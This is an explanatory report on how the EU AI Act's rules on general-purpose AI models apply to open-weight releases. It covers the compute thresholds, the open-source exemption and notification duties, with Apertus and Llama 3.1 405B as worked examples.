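# How the EU AI Act monitors open-weight general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

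## What the AI Act requires of AI models and who enforces it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the first comprehensive law on AI in the world. Most of it concerns finished products that use AI. It bans a few practices and sets safety requirements for systems used in areas such as hiring, exams and credit scoring. Chapter V concerns the large models on which those products are built. It applies both to companies that sell access to a model and to companies that let anyone download one for free, and it places the most capable models under ongoing supervision before any of them has caused harm. This supervision is difficult in practice for downloadable models, because a company no longer controls a model once it has given it away.

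### Weights and open models

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far its output falls from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Running the model requires only the weights and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic. At two bytes per number, a common format, a model with one billion weights is a file of about two gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more and need racks of specialised chips, but people can still copy them like any other file.

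A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests can log what people ask, block abusive accounts, repair a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. A company that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, train it further, and remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Deleting the original does not affect the copies. In March 2023, somebody used a file-sharing network to leak the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but they kept circulating.

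The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters a good deal under the Act, though people often call any downloadable model "open source". An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, even if its licence forbids commercial use or excludes certain users or purposes. An open-source model comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Some definitions are stricter. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the training code and a detailed account of the training data.

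The AI Act does not define "open-weight". Releasing a model openly reduces a company's duties only if the model qualifies for an exemption, which requires, among other things, a free and open-source licence. A company can therefore publish its model's weights and still not qualify.

### Which models and which companies the Act covers

The Act treats models and systems separately. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model becomes an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows a broad exclusion for open-source AI systems in Article 2. That exclusion does not cover models, which have a narrower exemption in Article 53.

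Article 3(63) defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of different tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream products. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but it excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

This definition has no numerical threshold, so companies had no simple way to check whether their models met it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a threshold for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that training takes. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images from text, or video from text.

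The figure comes from a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the Act that speaks of models with at least a billion parameters, which for this purpose means a billion weights. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight per token, a token being a fragment of a word:

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

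Under that rule, a model with a billion weights reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, which is a lot of text for such a small model but within the range developers now use. The Commission proposed a lower threshold in its consultation draft, then raised it because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

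The compute threshold is only indicative, and there are exceptions both above and below it. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, which exceeds the threshold and produces text but is not general-purpose because it does one narrow task. A chess engine or weather model trained with the same amount of compute would not be general-purpose either. A model below the threshold can still count if it is unusually versatile. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

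The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Under the definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* reproduces beside the official text, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The negative effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so nobody has to show that a model has already caused harm. In practice, the stricter rules apply to a model if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models, or if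 the Commission designates it.

The duties fall on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". *Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission counts downloads as a way of doing this, along with paid programming interfaces, cloud services and models built into apps. A free download is therefore enough, wherever the developer is based. However, Article 3(10) requires the model to be supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". This leaves some room to argue that a hobbyist or a university group is not covered, but little room to argue the same for a company that publishes weights to win customers for its other services.

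### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk. The table is based on the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* and on the Commission's published answers about the guidelines.

| Duty | Article | Who owes it | Open-source exemption possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
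| Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request | 53 | Every provider | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Give information to firms that build the model into their products | 53 | Every provider | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | 54 | Providers based outside the EU | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | Every provider | No |
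| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | Every provider | No |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | 55 | Systemic risk only | No |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Systemic risk only | No |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55 | Systemic risk only | No |
| Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack | 55 | Systemic risk only | No |

The first tier mostly requires documentation, so that a company building a medical chatbot on someone else's model can find out what that model can and cannot do. The second tier deals with large-scale harm. It includes adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking a model to see whether it will, for example, help a user break into a computer network. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the kinds of harm officials have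 in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act applies the same list of duties to all models in the tier, but some of them fit open-weight models poorly. The cybersecurity duty is partly meant to prevent theft, which is no longer a concern once the developer has published the weights, so for these models it matters mostly before release. Mitigation is also limited after release, because a developer can add a filter to a model on its own servers but not to copies that other people run.

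### How the exemption and its exception came about

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by use, and general-purpose models have no single use. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the political debate. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that included duties for providers of "foundation models", its term for roughly the same category. The Parliament proposed an exemption for open-source AI components but expressly excluded foundation models from it.

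In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company developing such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and Mistral was known for releasing its weights openly. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. The deal set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for a small top tier, those with systemic risk. Open-source developers were exempt from some of the light duties unless their model was in the top tier.

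The compromise is reasonable, whatever bargaining lay behind it. The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and innovation and that their openness provides transparency. That is a fair reason to waive documentation, since outsiders can examine the model themselves, but not to waive a safety test. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer because its architecture is public, and it may be harder to contain.

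### Who enforces the rules

The EU, not the member states, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office as having "sole authority" over these provisions. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal standing. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore makes any decision against a model provider, and it also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade with the countries where most of the large developers are based.

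National authorities supervise most AI systems. If they need information about a model to do this, they can ask the AI Office to request it from the provider. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities, and can formally warn the AI Office about a particular model. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines.

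### When the duties began to apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers began on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, so for a year it could not punish breaches of those duties.

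The AI Office spent that year discussing risk assessments with the developers of the most advanced models, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as still the preferred first step, with the new powers held back for cases where talks are not enough.

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under Article 111(3) as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This is a sizeable gap for open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, both published in 2024, fall within it, and people will have been downloading and altering them for more than two years by the deadline.

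### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. It left unchanged Articles 51 to 55, which classify these models and set their providers' duties, Articles 88 to 94, which give the Commission its powers over providers, and Article 101, which covers fines.

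It did alter some things around the edges of the model rules:

- The Commission lost its power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, a step that would have given a code general validity across the EU. It must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.
- The AI Office gained wider control over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. For those systems it can now enter business premises in the EU and copy records. A developer that only publishes weights, and runs no product on top of them, stays outside these inspection powers.
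- A new Article 64(3) entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement. It sets no figure and leaves the ordinary budget procedure in charge.
- Model providers may now, where strictly necessary and under safeguards, process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable safeguards and correct reported misuse. A recital adds that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, such as through an open-source release, presumably because a developer cannot fix copies it does not hold. Chapter V has no comparable allowance for models with systemic risk.

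### Which of the documents bind

Three documents describe companies' duties, but only the AI Act is law. As an EU regulation, it is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, without national legislation.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out how it interprets the Act. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk is set in Article 51 of the Act, while the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models appears only in the guidelines, so a provider could contest the lower threshold in court without challenging the Act itself.

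The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and delivered in July 2025, is voluntary. The Commission and the member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a repost of the Commission's announcement. A provider that follows the Code is not legally presumed to comply, as a recital of the Omnibus confirms, whereas one that follows a harmonised European standard (a formal technical specification) is presumed to comply with whatever the standard covers. A provider that declines to sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

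## Apertus: what the open-source exemption covers and when it ends

In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a family of language models called Apertus. Apertus is a good test case for the Act's open-source exemption because its developers wanted it to comply with the Act's data rules from the start and published nearly everything about it. They are also based outside the EU, so every part of the exemption has some value to them.

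*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that the larger version, with 70 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24. Both figures are more than sixty times the threshold for general-purpose models and about a third below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The smaller version, with 8 billion weights, took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is also above the general-purpose threshold.

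A university might fall outside the Act altogether, because Article 2(6) excludes models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, and the provider duties cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, calls the limits of commercial activity a "somewhat open question". Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a non-profit can count as acting commercially if it supplies goods in a business context, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count.

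That argument would be hard to make for Apertus. Its makers invite companies to build on it, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* names users such as a news outlet in Basel and the canton of Ticino, which uses it to translate sensitive government documents. The makers also behave as providers. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 14 July 2026 as the date the current version, Apertus 1.5, went on the EU market.

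### What falls away and what stays

Article 53(2) lifts two duties from the provider of a qualifying open model, and Article 54(6) lifts one more:

- **Documentation for the authorities.** This covers the model's design, training, data, compute, energy use and test results.
- **Documentation for downstream developers.** Other providers must supply this without waiting for companies to ask.
- **An EU representative.** Other providers based outside the EU must appoint one before the model goes on the EU market. The representative checks that the paperwork exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office on the provider's behalf. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

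For Apertus, the exemption from appointing an authorised representative is probably the most valuable. The makers already publish their training code, data recipes, intermediate versions of the weights and a set of documents for the AI Act, so the exemption from documentation saves them little. A representative would be a new, continuing expense that a German or French university would never face. The makers left the representative's name blank in the training summary, as a provider relying on Article 54(6) would. A small team that publishes its weights with a two-page description gains more from the documentation exemption.

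Developers of every open model must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The European Commission's *Recital 104* justifies these requirements by noting that an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data went into a model or how the developer respected copyright. Apertus's makers must meet both requirements even though, unlike most open-weight developers, they do not keep their data secret.

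Apertus's developers did more than most to respect copyright. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away. The developers applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 retroactively, deleting those sites' pages even from crawls made as early as 2013. They also left about one token in fifty out of the prediction task during training, which makes the model much less able to recite long passages word for word.

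The training summary has been less successful, even though the developers published their whole training set. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, graded the summary C for transparency and C+ for usefulness. The developers ticked a box to say they used crawlers but gave no details, so that part of the form scored about 2 per cent.

### The licence

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. If the licence withholds any of these rights, the model does not qualify. The European Commission explains each right in its guidelines.

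*Access* means that anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may verify users for safety reasons, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. *Use* means that the provider will not charge for use or invoke its intellectual property to restrict it. The licence may still require credit and require anyone who passes the model on to keep the same terms. *Modification* means that anyone can alter the model freely. *Distribution* means that anyone can pass on the original or their altered version. Unless the licence has a same-terms clause, they can sell the altered version under a closed licence.

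A research-only licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption, because it withholds the right to use the model commercially. The first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023, had such a licence, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. If the Act had applied then, Meta would have owed the full set of documents for a model it saw as a contribution to research, unless the exclusion for scientific research had covered it.

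Meta's later licences are more generous but still don't qualify for the exemption. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lets most companies use the model commercially for free, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must request a separate licence from Meta. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause. The exemption depends on the text of the licence, and the Commission gives user thresholds as an example of a disqualifying term, so the clause matters even though few companies are that large and hardly any European developer will notice it. Meta also withholds Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, which is difficult to reconcile with a right of access for anyone. Meta must therefore provide the documentation for its Llama models, although it has until August 2027 for those it released before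 August 2025.

Both Llama licences also incorporate an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model. Such policies are common, but their status is less clear. The Commission generally requires a licence to allow use for any purpose, but it lets licensors add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and rest on objective criteria. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes this allowance and the added examples of good and bad licences. A licensor could presumably ban users from building chemical weapons but not from criticising the developer. Many policies contain both kinds of restriction, and nobody has yet ruled on one.

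### Money and personal data

The provider also must not monetise the model, but the guidelines and the recital behind them differ on what this means. The European Commission's *Recital 103* counts providing "technical support or other services" related to the model as monetisation. On a literal reading, a company that gave its model away and sold optional support would lose the exemption. Many open-source software companies make their money by selling such support.

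The Commission takes a narrower view in its guidelines, based on whether people can get and run the model without paying. A company that publishes its weights under a permissive licence can sell optional support or a premium version with extra features and keep the exemption. It loses the exemption if customers have to buy support before they can download the model, or if the model does not work without a paid service. It also loses it if academics use the model free while businesses pay, or if the model is available only on the company's own website behind a paywall or surrounded by paid advertising. Deals between microenterprises, which in EU law have fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, do not affect the exemption.

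The Commission's guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital lets a provider use personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Under the guidelines, demanding personal data is equivalent to charging a price unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it.

### Published information

The last condition is that the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage must be public, in a form clear enough for others to use. Usage information has to cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. The condition does not cover the training data or code. A model can therefore be open enough for the AI Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

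### Does Apertus qualify?

Apertus publishes more than the exemption requires, and its main licence, Apache 2.0, grants all four required rights. Two details of how its makers distribute it may complicate its case for the exemption.

Apertus has an acceptable use policy on top of its licence. A contributor to *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quoted a clause in the policy for the original release that requires users to indemnify the two universities against claims arising from their use of the model. The clause does not forbid any use, but it could make use expensive. It hardly counts as a safety term, because it protects the universities rather than the public.

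The other is the download page, where, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, anyone who wants the files must agree to share an email address and username with the makers. An email address is usually personal data. The guidelines allow the makers to use it only to protect the model's security. If they use it to count users or send announcements, a strict reader of the guidelines would call that monetisation, however little money is involved.

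Apertus probably qualifies for the exemption anyway. As noted in the forum thread, anyone who has downloaded the model can redistribute it under Apache 2.0 alone, and people who get it from them need not accept the use policy. They also would not have to fill in the download form, which asks for an email address. The Commission would also gain little from pursuing a provider that already publishes most of the documentation. Still, if eligibility is debatable even for a model this open, developers whose releases are less open have reason to read the conditions closely.

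### When the exemption ends

The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk, whatever its licence. A model that passes the compute threshold has systemic risk from that moment. A designated model normally has it from when the Commission informs the provider. The guidelines provide no grace period in either case.

Apertus's makers would then have to meet all the obligations the exemption had spared them, including appointing an EU representative, as well as the four safety duties of Article 55. If crossing the compute threshold triggered these duties, they would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training began. They could argue that the model was well behind the leading ones, and ETH Zurich's Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, describes Apertus as "not about competing with frontier models". The duties would still apply while the Commission considered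 the argument.

Apertus could cross the threshold without an obviously new model, because the Commission treats all further training by the same provider as part of the same model's life. For Apertus 1.5, the makers trained the original weights of the 70-billion-parameter version on another 2 trillion tokens. At the original ratio of compute to tokens, that brings the total to roughly 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, before any fine-tuning. About 5 trillion more tokens would take it over the threshold. A new model with 120 billion parameters would cross it on the original 15 trillion tokens.

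The Apertus team has access to enough hardware to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the original training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips once everything was working. At that rate, the same chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half months, and the Swiss supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 of them. The team lists larger models first among its future directions, and EPFL promises "increasingly capable versions" over the coming years. But a publicly funded project might choose not to cross the threshold, since it could stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and keep its exemption.

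The documentation would take little work because most of it exists, but the safety duties would take much more. Before the first release, the team ran standard benchmarks and then tested the models by hand for dangerous answers, including on chemical, biological and nuclear topics, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified a delay. This testing was reasonable for a model of this size, but Article 55 requires standardised protocols, state-of-the-art tools and risk assessment for as long as the model is in use.

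Apertus's makers would also have trouble correcting a fault after release. When people ask them to delete personal data, they update the filters in their data pipeline and release new weights. Swiss AI advises users to download the latest weights every six months. A safety fix would have to be distributed the same way, and users could ignore it.

### The argument over exempting open models

Apertus is fairly good evidence for the official claim that open models help research and innovation. EPFL researchers have used it as one of the foundations of an open framework for medical language models, and the Basel news outlet runs it locally to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Neither needed the makers' permission or a contract. The exemption also removes some duties that fit open release badly. A company selling access to a model can send documentation to its customers, but an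 open developer may not know who is building on its work. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says the waived requirements would be redundant or impractical for openly shared models.

Open-source developers have grounds to complain that the conditions are too narrow or too vague. The guide first says that acceptable use restrictions disqualify a licence, then that proportionate safety restrictions may be permissible. This is slightly perverse, because a developer who forbids dangerous uses has to be ready to show that each prohibition is proportionate, while one who forbids nothing qualifies without argument. The meaning of commercial activity is also unsettled, and a developer who offers paid support has to trust that a court would accept the Commission's narrower reading.

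The test for open source is narrow for a defensible reason: it stops companies from advertising a model as open source and collecting the regulatory benefit while keeping control over who may compete with them. Misjudging whether the exemption applies is also not ruinous for most developers, since those who lose it have to complete paperwork and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition of open source but warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". The complaint that the test is vague is harder to answer, though the Commission could deal with much of it by publishing its view of a dozen widely used licences and use policies.

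Another complaint is that openness doesn't show whether a model is safe. The official argument that open models are already transparent is weak here, because exempt providers must publish a model's capabilities and limitations but not its test results. Article 53 requires the ordinary documentation to include the testing process and evaluation results, so the authorities can know less about a model that is open in the Act's sense than about a closed one.

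Publishing more about a model does not make it behave better either. On a multilingual benchmark of harmful content, where lower scores are better, Hernández-Cano and colleagues report scores of 38 to 58 per cent for the large Apertus model, depending on the language and type of harm, and 21 to 45 per cent for other open-weight models. The other models' figures are averages, so the two ranges are not directly comparable, but they give no sign that the more transparent model is safer.

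The best argument for the exemption is that it waives no safety duty. A closed model trained with the same compute as Apertus, 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, would not have to undergo adversarial testing either. Abolishing the exemption would require providers of models like Apertus to produce more documents but not to run more tests. Exempt providers must still cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3), and the AI Office can download and test an open model without permission.

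That reply is convincing as long as the dangerous models are in the upper tier. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of training compute, so a model could stay below 10^25 FLOP, have a permissive licence and still be among the most capable available. It would keep the exemption until the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

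## Llama 3.1 405B: crossing the compute threshold and notifying the Commission

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its Llama 3 family. Training it took far more compute than the threshold for systemic risk, while Apertus was about a third below that threshold. Meta disclosed how many weights the model has and how much text it was trained on, so anyone can check the calculation that places it in the systemic-risk tier.

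### The calculation

The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The six comes from adding the operations in the two halves of a training step. For each token, computing the model's output takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, gives the same total for training compute. That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold. The model would have crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training.

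The formula is this simple only because Llama 3.1 is a *dense* model, which uses every weight to process every token. Many newer models are *mixtures of experts*, which route each token through a small share of their weights. The usual practice for these models is to count only the weights each token uses, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

Whether idle weights are counted can decide which tier a model is in. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion weights with 22 billion active at a time, on 36 trillion tokens. Counting only the active weights gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold, while counting all of them would give 5.1 × 10^25, five times the threshold. The European Commission offers the simple formula only for dense models, but its general method also leaves out idle weights, because it multiplies the number of passes through the model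 by the operations in each pass.

### What counts as training compute

For the 10^25 threshold, providers must add up the *cumulative* compute, which the Commission takes to mean, as a general rule, everything that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. (For models below the upper tier it counts only the compute that directly updates the weights.) An annex to the guidelines gives examples of both kinds:

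| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and any later training by the same provider | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
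| Experiments that only taught the developers something | No |
| Training a "teacher" model that this model learns to imitate | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

The rule on synthetic data can add a lot to a model's compute total. Suppose a developer used Llama 3.1 405B to generate ten trillion tokens and kept the best trillion to train a new model. At two operations per weight per token, generating the data would take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about four-fifths of the threshold. All of that compute would count, including the compute used for the nine trillion discarded tokens. If the data were publicly accessible, none of it would count. The Commission's reason is that people may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text, but the exemption favours developers who share their data.

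When models are merged, their training compute is also added together. A developer who merged two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would have a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls in the upper tier, even if the merging took almost no computing.

The exclusion for teacher models is harder to defend. *Distillation* means training a small model to imitate a larger one, the teacher, and it transfers capability with relatively little compute. The compute used to train the teacher does not count toward the small model's total, although the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher does. A developer could therefore use several times 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher, then publish a small model that gets much of its ability from the teacher but stays well below the threshold.

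Providers may estimate the total from the model's design, as above, or from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for eight weeks. Low-precision operations are faster but count the same as any others.

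The provider must estimate training compute to within 30 per cent, in its best judgement, and document its assumptions. The margin does not affect Llama 3.1 405B, which would be far above the threshold even at the bottom of the range. It matters more for a model such as Apertus 1.5, whose rough figure of 7.6 × 10^24 could be as high as 9.9 × 10^24 within the same margin, just below the threshold.

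### The deadline for a model from 2024

The transition rule for models released before August 2025 gives Meta until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies the rule to such models throughout their lifecycle, so further training by Meta should not bring the date forward. Meta also does not have to retrain the model or make it unlearn data if that is impossible for past actions, if information about the data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be disproportionately burdensome. It must disclose and justify any such gaps in its copyright policy and training summary.

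The later deadline presumably also covers notification. In August 2025 the Commission expected companies to notify it within two weeks of models with systemic risk that they had trained, were training or were planning to train, but only if they intended to place those models on the market after 2 August. Meta may therefore not have to notify the Commission of Llama 3.1 405B until the model is three years old.

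### Notifying before training begins

If Meta planned the same model today, it would have no transition period and would have to notify the Commission much earlier. Article 52(1) requires notice "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that large training runs need so much planning, including reserving computing power, that a developer can know the total compute before training finishes.

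The Commission goes a little further and expects a provider to estimate the total before the main run starts. With 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens in its plan, Meta would already know then that the model would cross the threshold, so the two-week notification period would begin. On the hardware assumptions above, training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks. If the notification period started only at that point, Meta could notify the Commission when the run was half over.

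A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but the Commission's guidelines say it should track its actual and planned compute throughout training and any further development. It should notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. This test is arguably looser than the Act's wording, under which the provider must *know* that the model will cross, and a provider could contest it because the guidelines are not binding.

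The notice itself can be short. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, in particular:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 3.8 × 10^25
- how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations.

Neither item shows whether the developer plans to publish the weights. The omission is odd because Recital 112 calls early notice "especially important" for planned open-source releases, since compliance may be harder to ensure after release. The AI Office would have to ask the developer or find out through the informal contact it encourages during training.

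### Contesting the classification

When notifying the Commission, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the provider bears the burden of proof. It can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning it does not match the most advanced models. If training has not begun, the evidence has to be a forecast, such as benchmark scores predicted from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data and training techniques, and the tools it will use.

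The provider can instead accept that the model is among the most advanced and argue that it is harmless for some other reason. The Commission rejects the most obvious reason, existing or planned safeguards, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. This is especially sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove many of the safeguards.

The Commission decides whether a model is among the most advanced by comparing it with the leading models at the time of notification, so the standard changes over time. It considers both the model's likely capabilities and how far it exceeds the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was among the leading models by compute in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that year, took the same amount of compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It estimates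 that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times as much.

An exact copy of Llama 3.1 405B notified today would therefore have a respectable case against the presumption, and the original would have a better one in August 2027. A new model trained with the same compute might not have one, because developers have found better data and training methods since 2024. The provider must also present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which suggests that the Commission does not expect to accept many such arguments.

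Sending arguments does not suspend the duties, even though Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. What happens next depends on that answer:

- **If the Commission rejects the arguments**, the model stays in the upper tier, and the provider has owed the duties since the model crossed the threshold. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.
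- **If the Commission accepts them**, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

If the Commission accepted a provider's argument that its model does not present systemic risks, the open-source exemption would presumably apply again, provided the model had a qualifying licence, which Llama does not. Accepting the argument is also riskier when the model's weights will be public. If the Commission reversed its decision a year later, the provider would owe the safety duties again but could not apply new safeguards to copies already downloaded.

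A provider's right to request a reassessment depends on how its model entered the systemic-risk tier. Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can request one after six months if it has new reasons. The article gives no such right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold, and Article 52(2) provides for arguments only "with its notification". A model that was among the best when its developer notified the Commission could therefore remain in the tier long after better models appeared.

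### A warning, not a request for permission

Notification alerts the AI Office to a model, but Article 52 does not require the provider to get approval or wait before proceeding. A company could send the notice, start training the next day and publish the weights when it finished, provided it met its other duties.

The main benefit of notice before training is that it gives the AI Office time to talk to the developer before the weights become public. With an eight-week run followed by fine-tuning and testing, it would have some months. But a notice sent before training can include little information about the model's capabilities, because the model does not exist yet. The AI Office has to learn about these from other sources, including the safety report that signatories of the Code of Practice must submit by the time of release.

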